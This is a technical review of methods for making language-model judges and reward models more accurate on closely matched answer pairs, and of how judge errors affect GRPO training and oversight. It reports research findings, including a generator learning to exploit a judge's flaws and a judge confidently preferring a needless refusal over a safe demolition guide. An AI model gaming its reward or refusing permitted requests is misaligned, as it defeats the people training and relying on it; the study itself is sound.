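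$$w = \frac{p^-}{p^+ + p^-}.$$

This is the probability that the judge currently gives to the wrong winner. With scores of 0.9 and 0.1 the weight is 0.10, and with scores of 0.6 and 0.5 it is 0.45. Close pairs therefore keep their influence while easy ones lose theirs, whatever strength the raters stated. The weight made a large difference to a judge built from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model:

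| Judge | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Instruction following | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar, plain Bradley–Terry loss | 69.2% | 58.7% | 77.2% |
| BTPO without the weight | 59.1% | 58.5% | 62.1% |
| BTPO | 70.5% | 61.4% | 81.6% |

Feng and colleagues argue that earlier reinforcement learning methods give every pair the same weight, which leads judges to overfit the pairs they already rank correctly. This is only partly true of GRPO, because a group of judgements that are all correct has no effect on training. The version of BTPO without the weight is also a weak comparison, because it keeps pushing scores apart for pairs the judge already ranks correctly. The scalar judge is a fairer comparison, and BTPO beats it by 1 to 4 points.

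BTPO has the opposite weakness to the scaled loss, because it gives the most weight to the labels that the judge has the best reason to reject. If a label is wrong and the judge gives the better response 0.8 and the other 0.2, the pair gets a weight of 0.80, eight times that of the easy pair above. BTPO gained least over the scalar judge on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, which contain many doubtful labels, and most on mathematics, where the labels should be cleaner. These results fit the explanation, but written reasoning may simply be more useful in mathematics.

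A developer could combine the two ideas by weighting pairs according to label reliability instead of rating difference. A close pair would then count fully if ten raters agreed on it, but for little if their votes were split. ResponseRank's result with annotator agreement is the nearest evidence that this might work, but its main results don't separate close pairs from distant ones either.

HelpSteer2-Preference's validation set could be used to test judges by strength of preference, but it is too small to give a conclusive result. It has 352 pairs, of which about 150 should be slight preferences. The standard error of a judge's accuracy on those is about 4 percentage points, which is larger than the gain from any of these losses on RewardBench as a whole.

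## What else has been tried to improve verdicts on close pairs?

Apart from voting and difference-scaled objectives, researchers have had judges reason longer about doubtful pairs, list the differences between two outputs before deciding, and declare ties. They have also trained judges on both orders of a pair. Each method addresses a likely cause of errors on close pairs, but only the work on ties reports results separately for pairs of similar quality, while the other studies report results only for whole benchmarks.

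### More reasoning when the first verdict is doubtful

A judge that writes out its reasoning for every pair spends hundreds of tokens even on pairs it could decide at once. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CAMEL*, describe a 14-billion-parameter judge that names a winner immediately and reasons further only if it is unsure. Its confidence is the gap between the log-probabilities of its two possible verdicts:

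$$c = \big|\log P(\text{A}) - \log P(\text{B})\big|$$

If $c$ is at least 5, the first verdict stands. Otherwise the judge writes a comparison of the responses and gives a final verdict, which may differ from the first. A value of 5 means odds of about 148 to 1, so the judge reconsiders unless it gives its first verdict a probability above 99.3%.

In one example, two responses explain F-centers, defects that give some crystals their color. The correct response places an electron in the gap left by a missing negative ion, and the other places a positive ion there. CAMEL first chose the wrong response with a confidence of 1.62, or about 83%. Its written comparison of the two then identified the error.

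Zhu and colleagues trained the judge with GRPO and rewarded only the final verdict. To keep it from simply repeating its first answer, they used every training pair twice, once with "A" forced as the first verdict and once with "B". These are the results on three benchmarks:

| | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of pairs with confidence of 5 or more | 67.3% | 58.7% | 33.9% |
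| First verdicts wrong, confidence of 5 or more | 3.0% | 12.5% | 22.9% |
| First verdicts wrong, confidence below 5 | 19.0% | 37.3% | 42.9% |
| Accuracy with first verdicts only | 90.5% | 74.8% | 65.2% |
| Accuracy with reasoning when confidence is below 5 | 92.4% | 81.9% | 69.1% |
| Accuracy with reasoning on every pair | 92.8% | 84.2% | 71.6% |
| Average tokens per pair, reasoning below 5 | 298 | 505 | 1,114 |

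The confidence score sorts pairs well. Those below the threshold account for two-thirds to four-fifths of the wrong first verdicts. However, the score greatly overstates the judge's reliability. Verdicts with a stated probability above 99.3% should be wrong less than 1% of the time, but on JudgeBench they were wrong 22.9% of the time.

How many tokens CAMEL saves depends on how many pairs are hard. On RewardBench, it writes about a third as many tokens as a 32-billion-parameter RM-R1 judge, which writes about 900 per pair. On RM-Bench, where RM-R1 writes about 1,100 per pair, CAMEL writes less than half as many. Raising the threshold to 7 nearly doubled CAMEL's tokens on RewardBench and added only 0.1 points of accuracy. On RM-Bench, it increased tokens by 55% and accuracy by 2.3 points. CAMEL can save less on JudgeBench, because two-thirds of the pairs there fall below the threshold of 5.

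Further reasoning also fails to correct some confident mistakes. When a user asked how best to destroy an old building on their own property, CAMEL preferred a refusal to a guide to safe demolition with more than 99% confidence. It still preferred the refusal when made to reconsider. Forced reasoning corrected 44% of the confident errors on RM-Bench, but only about one in six on the other two benchmarks.

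Reinforcement learning may have contributed as much as the extra reasoning. A version that Zhu and colleagues trained with GRPO to give only a verdict scored 83.5% on RM-Bench, compared with CAMEL's 81.9%, but did worse than CAMEL on JudgeBench. The forced first verdicts seem to have made little difference. When the judge reasoned about every pair, it averaged 82.9% over the three benchmarks with forced first verdicts and 82.7% without them.

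Low confidence also doesn't always mean a small quality gap. A judge may be unsure about two solutions to a difficult problem even though one is right and the other wrong, or sure about two nearly equal answers because one is longer. Zhu and colleagues sorted pairs by the judge's confidence, not by rating difference, so their results can't separate the effects of low confidence from those of a small quality gap.

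*Reason Only When Needed* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses disagreement between samples to decide when a model should reason at length. The model answers a question five times and stops if at least four answers match. Otherwise it reasons at length several times, and a scoring model picks the best attempt. On a set of mathematics problems, this used about a third less computation than reasoning every time and raised accuracy from 75.2% to 78.4%. However, the test did not involve comparing two outputs.

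### Listing the differences before deciding

A judge can pick the right winner for a bad reason, for example because the better response also happens to be longer. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RIGHTDIFF*, try to prevent this by making the judge work through four steps:

1. It lists up to six differences between the responses, with quotations, and marks each as material or immaterial.
2. It turns the material differences into two to five rules that don't mention either response.
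3. It decides which response does better on each rule, or calls that rule a tie.
4. It weighs the results and names an overall winner. It can't declare an overall tie.

Style, wording and length count as immaterial unless the user asked for something specific or the content is otherwise identical.

The judge first learned from 50,000 examples by a much larger model. That model wrote the rules without seeing the responses, so that it couldn't tailor them to a response it already preferred. Chen and colleagues then applied GRPO to 5,000 pairs that the judge had got right in two to six of eight attempts. The reward is

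$$R = [\text{right winner}]\cdot\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k.$$

Here $K$ is the number of items (differences and rules) in a reference list, and $s_k$, between 0 and 1, is how well the judge's own points match item $k$. A right verdict that fully matches two of four items earns 0.5, and a wrong verdict earns nothing. Another language model matches each of the judge's points to at most one item and ignores any points beyond the first $K$, so the judge gains nothing by being vague or listing every possible point.

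Chen and colleagues compared this reward with one for the right winner alone, using an 8-billion-parameter judge. They also tested the judges on pairs from HelpSteer3, where annotators had explained their choices:

| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | HelpSteer3 | HelpSteer3: right verdicts without matching reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 84.2% | 73.5% | 74.5% | 10.8% |
| Plus reward for the right winner | 85.4% | 71.8% | 75.1% | 22.5% |
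| Plus reward for the right winner and matching reasons | 86.1% | 76.1% | 77.7% | 4.6% |

Rewarding the judge only for picking the right winner doubled how often it reached the right verdict with reasons that didn't match the reference reasons. It also lowered accuracy on RM-Bench, which tests resistance to misleading style. The last column favors RightDiff, because its training rewarded the same kind of match and a language model wrote the reference reasons from the annotators' comments. This bias doesn't affect the accuracy gains.

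Chen and colleagues report that RightDiff beats all open reward models, but they did not compare it with the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. The scalar model in that series with the same base model as RightDiff scored 7.6 points higher on RewardBench and 6.5 points higher on RM-Bench.

The method could help the judge compare two similar texts when one contains a small factual error. It seems less suited to pairs that differ only in clarity or format, because the judge must ignore most such differences. Splitting the results by HelpSteer3's ratings of preference strength would test this, but Chen and colleagues used only pairs on which the annotators agreed and reported one overall accuracy.

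### Training on both orders of a pair

To reduce position bias, developers often include each training pair twice, once in each order. With GRPO, this can fail for the most biased judges. Suppose a judge always picks the first response. Its judgements are all right when the better response comes first and all wrong when it comes second. The rewards within each group are then identical, so the judge learns nothing from either copy.

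Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *J4R*, link the two copies. Their judge writes 16 judgements of a pair in each order, and the advantage of a judgement with reward $R$ has two parts:

$$A = \frac{R-\mathrm{mean}_{\text{both orders}}}{\mathrm{std}_{\text{both orders}}} + \frac{R-\mathrm{mean}_{\text{same order}}}{\mathrm{std}_{\text{same order}}}$$

The judge that always picks the first response gets half of the 32 judgements right, so the first part is +1 for those and −1 for the rest, while the second part stays at zero. Training now discourages the judge from picking the first response when it is the worse one. This example can't be the full explanation, though, because training with the first part alone barely changed the judge.

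Xu and colleagues started from an existing judge with 7 billion parameters and trained it on about 10,000 pairs of right and wrong answers to mathematics and logic questions. They tested it on JudgeBench and on their own ReasoningJudgeBench, which has 1,483 pairs. A verdict counted as accurate only if the judge was right in both orders, and as consistent if it chose the same response both times:

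| Training | JudgeBench: accurate | JudgeBench: consistent | ReasoningJudgeBench: accurate | ReasoningJudgeBench: consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting judge | 49.1% | 68.9% | 37.7% | 68.6% |
| GRPO, each pair in one order | 52.0% | 73.4% | 41.3% | 75.5% |
| GRPO, both orders as separate examples, twice the training time | 51.7% | 77.7% | 42.0% | 78.0% |
| J4R, both orders linked | 56.9% | 81.1% | 45.0% | 80.5% |

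Linking the two orders of a pair worked better than the alternatives and took no extra training time. But most of the gain in accuracy came from consistency, and the judge got only slightly better at recognizing the right answer. On both JudgeBench and ReasoningJudgeBench, the share of contradictory verdicts fell by about 12 percentage points. The share of pairs judged correctly in both orders rose by 7 to 8 points, and the share judged wrongly in both rose by nearly 5. A judge that contradicts itself on a pair is right in exactly one of the two orders. If each such pair counts as half right, accuracy rose only from 64.7% to 66.3% on JudgeBench and from 53.4% to 54.8% on ReasoningJudgeBench.

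However, the training lowered accuracy from 83.3% to 77.8% on a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and from 70.0% to 67.7% on long answers to open-ended questions, though accuracy rose on summaries. A weaker starting model improved on all three.

JudgeBench and ReasoningJudgeBench, like RM-Bench, pair a correct answer with an incorrect one, so the study does not show how J4R would judge two good answers.

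### Allowing ties

*Each Prompt Matters* (2025), a report by the online shopping company Shopee on its language model CompassMax-V3-Thinking, describes a generative judge that can answer "A", "B" or "TIE". Shopee's researchers added 6,000 pairs labeled as ties to the judge's training data and rewarded it for matching the label. On the company's own test, the judge recognized 98.8% of ties, while an earlier scalar model with 8 billion parameters recognized 51.2%. Overall accuracy was 83.8% for the judge and 64.3% for the scalar model.

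The two judges differ in type and training, so the tie labels may explain only part of the improvement. The older model's result also depends on how close two scores had to be to count as a tie. The new judge might declare ties too readily. Its overall accuracy shows that it often named the right winner, but the test has no category between "about equal" and "better", so it can't show how often the judge calls a slight preference a tie. False ties would matter to Shopee, because an answer earns full reward in training if the judge rates it better than or equal to a reference answer.

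In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) separated justified ties from ties that hide a real difference. They started from a bias towards answers that display citations. When two answers had the same content, GPT-5.5 chose the one with citations 85.8% of the time. Telling the judge to ignore citations can stop this, but it might also make the judge overlook differences that matter.

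To find out, they built 100 pairs with a slight gap and 100 with a moderate one. Both answers in every pair reach the same correct conclusion, and the worse answer has citations. In the slight-gap pairs, the better answer is a little more specific, and in 96 of them at least one of the two annotators called a tie. In the moderate-gap pairs, the worse answer omits or weakens a step in the supporting evidence, and both annotators preferred the better answer in 91 of them. For example, two answers correctly say that descendants of the Black Seminoles settled in Coahuila, Mexico, but only one includes the evidence connecting the group there to the Black Seminoles.

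The judges saw each pair in both orders, under instructions of increasing strictness. The plain instruction asks for the better answer and allows a tie. "Correctness first" lets the judge use the completeness of the evidence to separate equally correct answers, but not citations or length. The strictest instruction demands a tie whenever both final answers are correct and the same. The table gives the share of verdicts that were ties, along with results for a two-step method described below:

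| Judge | Slight gap, plain | Slight gap, correctness first | Moderate gap, plain | Moderate gap, correctness first | Moderate gap, strictest | Moderate gap, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 32.2% | 99.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 98.0% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51.5% | 98.5% | 0.0% | 28.5% | 89.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 70.0% | 99.0% | 0.5% | 21.0% | 85.0% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | – | – | 0.0% | 8.0% | 74.5% | 1.5% |
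| Gemma-3-12B | – | – | 0.0% | 57.0% | 48.0% | 3.5% |

With the "correctness first" instruction, GPT-5.5 separated the two groups almost perfectly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 declared nearly as many justified ties but also missed more than a quarter of the moderate differences. Annotators had called a tie on only about 5 of the 42 moderate-gap pairs that Claude declared tied. The high rates under the strictest instruction are less surprising, since that instruction tells the judge to ignore the difference being tested. Zhao and colleagues include it as a stress test and don't recommend it.

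The three commercial judges still chose the correct answer over a wrong one at least 93% of the time, so testing a judge only on obvious cases would miss this problem.

The two-step method avoids most of the false ties. The judge first rewrites both answers as records with fixed fields for the conclusion, supporting facts, reasoning and any missing support, leaving out the citations, and then compares the records. The commercial judges declared a tie on every pair with identical content, and all five judges preferred the better answer in at least 96.5% of the moderate-gap comparisons. All five had done at least as well on the moderate-gap comparisons with the plain instruction, so the advantage of the two-step method is that it removes the bias towards citations without hiding moderate differences.

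This method costs more than five times as much as a single verdict. It may also work less well outside this test, because the records have a field for missing support, the flaw the researchers built into the worse answers. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some of the judging may already happen in the first step.

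## When do errors on close pairs harm rankings and training?

Errors on close pairs do little harm when a judge ranks many texts of varied quality. They matter more when all the candidates are similar, and most in reinforcement learning, where GRPO can make as large an update from a tiny difference in score as from a big one.

### Ranking texts of varied quality

Brocai and Becker base their argument on the Bradley–Terry model, in which either verdict is almost equally likely when two texts' true scores are nearly equal. If the scores differ by 3, the wrong verdict is 20 times less likely than the right one. A single wrong verdict shifts the fitted scores by about the same amount in both cases. But random errors on close pairs raise a text's score in some comparisons and lower it in others, so they average out over many comparisons, while errors on distant pairs tend to shift a text's score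 in one direction.

The errors that remain on close pairs also do less damage to the ranking. Suppose a judge ranks 200 texts perfectly except that it swaps two neighbors. The Spearman correlation with the true order, which is 1 for identical rankings, falls by about two millionths. If the judge instead swaps the first and last texts, the correlation falls to 0.94.

Brocai and Becker tested the argument with simulated judges that all agreed with exactly 60% of human verdicts. Some judges spread their disagreements evenly over all pairs, and others concentrated them on distant pairs. Rankings got worse as more of the disagreements fell on distant pairs. The effect was smaller when judges guessed on close pairs instead of picking the text humans had rejected, and when judges agreed with humans more often.

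They then had six small language models compare texts from two educational collections. CLEAR contains school reading passages, which teachers had compared for ease of understanding. ASAP 2.0 contains student essays, which human raters had scored from 1 to 6. The models judged each pair in both orders, with pairs drawn from 200 texts in each collection. The table shows how often each model chose the same text both times and how well its overall ranking correlated with the human one. "Close" and "far" pairs are roughly the quarters with the smallest and largest differences in human scores.

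| Judge | CLEAR: consistent, close | CLEAR: consistent, far | CLEAR: ranking | ASAP: consistent, close | ASAP: consistent, far | ASAP: ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 72% | 90% | 0.691 | 74% | 85% | 0.677 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 66% | 96% | 0.825 | 62% | 84% | 0.674 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 70% | 92% | 0.755 | 65% | 94% | 0.726 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 73% | 97% | 0.788 | 77% | 94% | 0.690 |
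| Gemma-3-4B | 9% | 46% | 0.676 | 19% | 53% | 0.668 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 57% | 96% | 0.830 | 78% | 95% | 0.735 |

Gemma-3-4B gave contradictory judgments on 91% of the close pairs in CLEAR, yet its ranking was almost as good as GPT-5.4-nano's. Across the 12 combinations of judge and collection, ranking quality correlated strongly with consistency on far pairs (0.897) but only weakly with consistency on close pairs (0.245, not statistically significant).

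Twelve data points are too few to show that close pairs are unimportant. A rough 95% confidence interval for the weaker correlation runs from −0.4 to 0.7, and the points aren't independent, because the same six judges appear twice. The close pairs in ASAP also had identical human scores, so judges could be inconsistent on them but couldn't be shown to be wrong. Brocai and Becker point out that both collections come from education and that results may differ for chatbot answers.

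They also accept that close pairs will matter more as judges improve and when a leaderboard compares systems of nearly equal strength. Close pairs also matter more in best-of-N sampling from similar answers, as in Landesberg's study, because few pairs have quality gaps large enough to keep the ranking accurate. Even then, when a judge picks the worse of two answers, the user loses only the difference in quality between them.

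### How GRPO magnifies small differences

Since all the answers in a GRPO group come from the same model and prompt, many pairs are likely to be close in quality. The answers can also become harder to tell apart as training continues. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) describes how a fixed rubric stops separating answers once they all meet its criteria.

Errors on close pairs can harm GRPO training because GRPO divides each score's distance from the group mean by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If a judge scores a group of two answers 0.50 and 0.51, the standard deviation is 0.005 and the advantages are −1 and +1, the same as for scores of 0 and 1. If the difference of 0.01 is only the judge's error, it affects the language model's training as much as a real difference of 1 would.

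*Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) models how often such errors reverse an update. Let $d$ be the difference between an answer's true quality and the group's average, $\tau$ the standard deviation of the judge's random errors and $G$ the number of answers. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the probability that GRPO gives the answer an advantage with the wrong sign is

$$P(\text{wrong sign}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{|d|}{\tau\sqrt{1-1/G}}\right),$$

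where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table applies this to groups of eight, for an answer one standard deviation better than the group's average. The unit of measurement is the typical size of the judge's errors.

| True spread of quality | Share of score variance that is noise | Chance of the wrong sign | Spread of observed scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4% | almost 0% | 5.1 |
| 1 | 50% | 14% | 1.4 |
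| 0.2 | 96% | 42% | 1.0 |

With the division, all three groups have advantages of the same typical size. Without it, the last group's advantages are about a fifth as large as the first group's. They are still mostly noise, but they influence training less.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested this by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a scalar reward model. Removing the division raised the model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of answers to general requests, from 48.7% to 52.6%, and its score on Arena-Hard's creative writing prompts from 61.1% to 68.1%. The division made little difference in mathematics, where a program could mark each answer right or wrong without error.

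Dividing is not always harmful. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes recommendation systems that are rewarded by the share of people who named the item they recommend. In the worst case, the division gives an item named by one person out of 40 the same advantage as an item named by all 40. One training run with this reward became unstable after about 850 steps. Another run, with a different model and a control on length, remained stable, and the division improved its results.

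Random errors mainly make training less efficient, because they push the language model in different directions on different prompts. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the error in GRPO's estimate of the right update has a lower bound proportional to the noise variance divided by the variance of the rewards. Sampling more answers per prompt lowers this bound. A consistent bias is more dangerous, because it pushes the model the same way every time. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes this problem in image generation, where similar images get nearly equal scores and dividing by the scores' standard deviation magnifies the small differences. The image model can then learn to exploit the judge's flaws instead of making better pictures.

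### Attempts to limit the effect

*StructReward* (2026) excludes a group from training if the standard deviation of its rewards is below 0.0001. This removes groups whose scores are practically identical, but a group with scores of 0.50 and 0.51 would remain. The method also limits advantages to between −3 and +3, which has no effect with its groups of eight because the largest possible advantage is about 2.65.

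*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) instead trains the reward model to put larger gaps between its scores, so that real differences stand out from the noise. This can help only if the real differences grow more than the errors. If both grow by the same factor, GRPO cancels the change when it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Another approach replaces scores with ranks. Niu, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Absolute to Relative*, do this because scalar scores have no fixed range, so a few extreme values can dominate a group's average and standard deviation. The best answer in a group gets a reward of 1, the worst gets 0, and the rest are evenly spaced between them. But evenly spaced rewards can exaggerate the differences between close answers, as this invented group shows:

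| Judge's score | Advantage from scores | Advantage from ranks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −0.64 | −1.34 |
| 0.51 | −0.58 | −0.45 |
| 0.52 | −0.52 | 0.45 |
| 0.90 | 1.73 | 1.34 |

The first three answers correctly get similar scores, but their ranks are far apart, and the third gets rewarded although it is barely better than the first.

Ranks still improved results slightly. Niu and colleagues trained a small Qwen model with each of two existing scalar reward models. Switching from scores to ranks raised the Qwen model's WritingBench score from 72.9 to 73.6 with one reward model and from 73.1 to 74.7 with the other. The language model trained with ranks in *GOPO* (2026) matched GRPO's final validation reward at an earlier training step and won 52% of comparisons with the final GRPO model. Neither comparison shows whether ranks helped or hurt in groups of nearly equal answers.

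### RRC: turning comparisons into rewards

Another problem with using generative judges as a source of rewards is that their better rankings may not produce better language models. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a scalar and a generative judge from the same 3-billion-parameter model on HelpSteer3. The generative judge ranked answers much better on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, but language models trained with the two judges performed about equally well.

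The reward from a pairwise generative judge is usually the probability it gives to a sampled answer when comparing it with a reference answer. If the judge reasons first, however, its reasoning has usually determined the winner before it writes the verdict. The probability is then close to 0 or 1 and no longer shows how much better the answer is. Wang, Zhu and colleagues measured a similar effect in a pointwise generative judge that also reasoned before its verdict, with only 11.7% of its probabilities falling between 0.1 and 0.9. Two good answers might therefore score 0.97 and 0.98, and GRPO would magnify the difference.

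RRC uses only the winners of comparisons and offers two ways to turn them into rewards:

- In self-competitive ranking, the judge compares the sampled answers with one another, and each answer earns 0.1 points per win. A group of eight needs 28 comparisons.
- In anchor-guided ranking, the judge compares each sampled answer with a fixed set of answers, called anchors, which a reference model wrote before training. An answer earns 0.1 points for each anchor it beats. Eight answers and eight anchors need 64 comparisons.

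Both can decide each comparison by the majority of eight votes. If the votes in self-competitive ranking produce a cycle, RRC keeps the verdicts with the largest majorities and drops any that conflict with them.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues used several kinds of reward to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which reasoned before answering. The judges in this table also have 8 billion parameters:

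| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 | WildBench | MATH-500 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar score | 33.2 | 7.4 | 49.8 | 42.0 | 8.2 hours |
| Generative, probability | 35.8 | 7.8 | 48.3 | 41.2 | 10.5 hours |
| Generative, self-competitive ranking | 38.7 | 9.0 | 56.6 | 46.4 | 13.2 hours |
| Generative, anchor-guided ranking | 39.4 | 11.0 | 58.1 | 47.8 | 10.6 hours |
| Generative, anchor-guided ranking with eight votes | 41.3 | 11.2 | 59.8 | 48.6 | 11.8 hours |

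Extra computation doesn't explain the whole improvement. In a test with 3-billion-parameter judges, Wang, Zhu and colleagues gave the probability method as many judgements as RRC. The probability method still reached at most 32.8 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 36.4 for self-competitive ranking and 35.8 for anchor-guided ranking. They didn't test ranking by a scalar judge's scores, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain depends on using a generative judge.

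They argue that both methods produce rewards that reflect the size of the quality gap. This is doubtful for self-competitive ranking. If the judge puts eight answers in a consistent order, their win counts are always 7, 6, 5 and so on down to 0, whether the answers are nearly equal or far apart in quality, so GRPO computes the same eight advantages.

Anchors can preserve information about the size of the gap. Two nearly equal answers will often beat the same anchors and earn the same reward, while a much better answer will beat more of them. But dividing by the group's standard deviation can still magnify an error. If seven answers beat five anchors each and one wrong verdict leaves the eighth with four wins, the eighth answer's advantage is −2.65 and each of the others has an advantage of 0.38.

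### How much training can gain from a judge

Whether errors on close pairs matter depends on how many distant pairs the language model still produces. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, express this with a formula for what a judge adds. Suppose a language model writes two answers and the judge picks one. Let $|\Delta|$ be the quality gap and $q$ the probability that the judge picks the better answer. Compared with taking an answer at random, the average gain in quality is

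$$\text{Gap} = \mathbb{E}\big[|\Delta|\,(q-\tfrac12)\big] = \mu\,\nu, \qquad \mu = \mathbb{E}\,|\Delta|, \qquad \nu = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[|\Delta|\,(q-\tfrac12)\big]}{\mathbb{E}\,|\Delta|}.$$

Here μ measures how much the answers differ in quality, and ν is the judge's skill above chance, with each pair weighted by its quality gap. "Gap" refers to the difference between the model's ability to select good answers and its ability to write them.

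This invented example applies the formula to two stages of training. Early on, half the pairs have a quality gap of 0.40 and half have a gap of 0.02. Later, all pairs have a gap of 0.02. The judge is always right on 90% of the pairs with a gap of 0.40.

| Stage | Judge's accuracy on close pairs | Overall accuracy | μ | ν | Gain in quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 55% | 72.5% | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.0805 |
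| Early | 100% | 95% | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.0850 |
| Late | 55% | 55% | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.0010 |
| Late | 100% | 100% | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.0100 |
| Late | 30% | 30% | 0.02 | −0.20 | −0.0040 |

In the early stage, perfect verdicts on close pairs raise overall accuracy by 22.5 percentage points but increase the gain in quality by only 6%. In the late stage, they multiply the gain by ten, but it remains small because the answers hardly differ. The judge in the last row has a bias, for example towards long answers, that makes it prefer the worse answer in most close pairs. Training with this judge would slowly make the answers worse.

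Motwani and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently small training step raises average quality by about $\tfrac{\beta}{2}\,\text{Gap}$, where β is the size of the step. The reward in this proof is the share of comparisons an answer wins against the model's other answers. The result holds for an idealized update, so it doesn't guarantee progress with GRPO, which works from a few sampled answers at a time.

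Their training method is meant to keep both μ and ν from falling. A frozen copy of the starting model compares the sampled answers on one criterion at a time, such as plot or dialogue, and each answer's reward is its share of wins. Every 100 steps, they add a new criterion with half the total weight, so the language model has less time to exploit weaknesses in how the judge applies any one criterion. They use a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

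The table compares this method with versions that score each answer separately or use the full rubric from the start. The FictionBench figures are the share of comparisons in which the trained model's stories beat the original model's. The HealthBench figures, from a test of health advice, are the trained model's improvement in score over the original model.

| Reward | Criteria | FictionBench | HealthBench |
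|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | all from the start | 57.5% | +8.3% |
| Comparisons | all from the start | 69.6% | – |
| Separate scores | added gradually | 55.7% | +13.4% |
| Comparisons | added gradually | 73.9% | +14.6% |

Comparisons made a large difference in fiction but only a small one in health advice. Motwani and colleagues suggest that a judge can reliably score an answer without comparing it to another when the criteria are easy to check, such as whether it lists a treatment's side effects. People also preferred the full method's stories to those of the original model 70.5% of the time. These results fit the formula but don't test it directly, because a better reward could have worked by raising ν, keeping μ from falling, or both.

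### Why a more accurate judge can train a worse model

Pairwise accuracy on a fixed test set measures neither μ nor ν. It weights every pair equally, and the pairs don't change as the language model learns. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* that training with the more accurate judge often produced the language model that wrote worse.

A 32-billion-parameter reference judge, trained on story pairs from LitBench, agreed with readers' votes 79% of the time. Its verdicts were then used to train two types of smaller judges. Answer-only judges learned by imitation to name a winner immediately, while thinking judges learned with GRPO to reason first. A bonus for choosing correctly with the stories in either order had no real effect on the thinking judges, because GRPO cancels any multiplier shared by a whole group.

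At every size, the thinking judges agreed with the reference judge more often on a fixed set of story pairs. Raychev and colleagues then used both types of judge to train story-writing models. Each model wrote two new stories per prompt, the judge compared them in both orders, and the model trained on the verdict with DPO. The training data excluded pairs whose two verdicts contradicted each other.

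The reference judge then compared the stories from different stages of training, and the researchers converted its verdicts into Elo ratings. The table shows how far the best rating with an answer-only judge exceeded the best rating with a thinking judge of the same size:

| Writer's parameters | Judge's parameters | Lead of the answer-only judge's writer | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 4 billion | −35 | −134 to 49 |
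| 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4 billion | 0.6 billion | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4 billion | 1.7 billion | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4 billion | 4 billion | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4 billion | 8 billion | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4 billion | 14 billion | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8 billion | 4 billion | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The answer-only judge trained the higher-rated writer in seven of eight cases, and the interval excludes zero in five of them. The intervals don't cover the variation between repeated training runs, so the true uncertainty is larger. Higher accuracy didn't always help within one type of judge either. A thinking judge trained a better writer after 250 training steps, when its accuracy was 79.2%, than after 300 steps, when its accuracy was 82.3%.

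Close pairs may be part of the explanation. LitBench pairs stories by different people with clearly different numbers of upvotes, while the judge compared two stories by the same model during training. DPO doesn't magnify score differences as GRPO does, but the version used here ignores the size of the quality gap, so a wrong verdict on a close pair counts as much as one on an equally uncertain distant pair. But Raychev and colleagues didn't measure quality gaps in either set. They suggest the thinking judges may have learned reasoning that works on human stories but fails on the writer models' new ones.

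The reference judge may also have favored the answer-only judges, since it was one. When another language model compared 80 pairs of stories from the two types of training, it preferred the story by the writer trained with the answer-only judge in 42, too few to show a real difference. In the setting with a 4-billion-parameter writer and judge, 94% of the answer-only writer's stories began with the same line when its rating peaked.

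## How far can model judges be relied on for oversight when quality is close?

Oversight here means using a model's verdicts where people can't check every output, as in assessing research or arguments. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) says expertise, cost and time limit human evaluation, and it wants reward model benchmarks for such tasks. A judge can learn to reject arguments that experts consider very weak, but most leading models have so far done no better than chance at choosing between AI safety proposals, even when an expert saw a clear difference. On close pairs in research, experts often disagree so much that it's hard to test a judge.

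### Experts' ratings of arguments

People can often agree on whether a particular objection to utilitarianism is any good, even though nobody knows whether utilitarianism is true. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) introduces LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), which is based on this idea. Each item pairs a text that takes a position, on a subject such as ethics, decision theory or AI safety, with a critique of that text. Experts rate the critique from 0 to 1 overall and on several criteria, including how central its target is to the position, how successfully it attacks that target and how much of the critique is correct. Rating a short item takes 5 to 15 minutes. The raters don't see who or what wrote the critique, though they can often guess.

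One position is that a moral conclusion follows from two plain facts, that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that all her beliefs are true. One critique of it is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts gave this critique overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05, since the premise only reports what she believes, but Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, rated it 0.9. Another critique opens in almost the same words but is aimed at the second premise, which does bring in a moral claim. The experts rated that one 0.95, 1 and 1.

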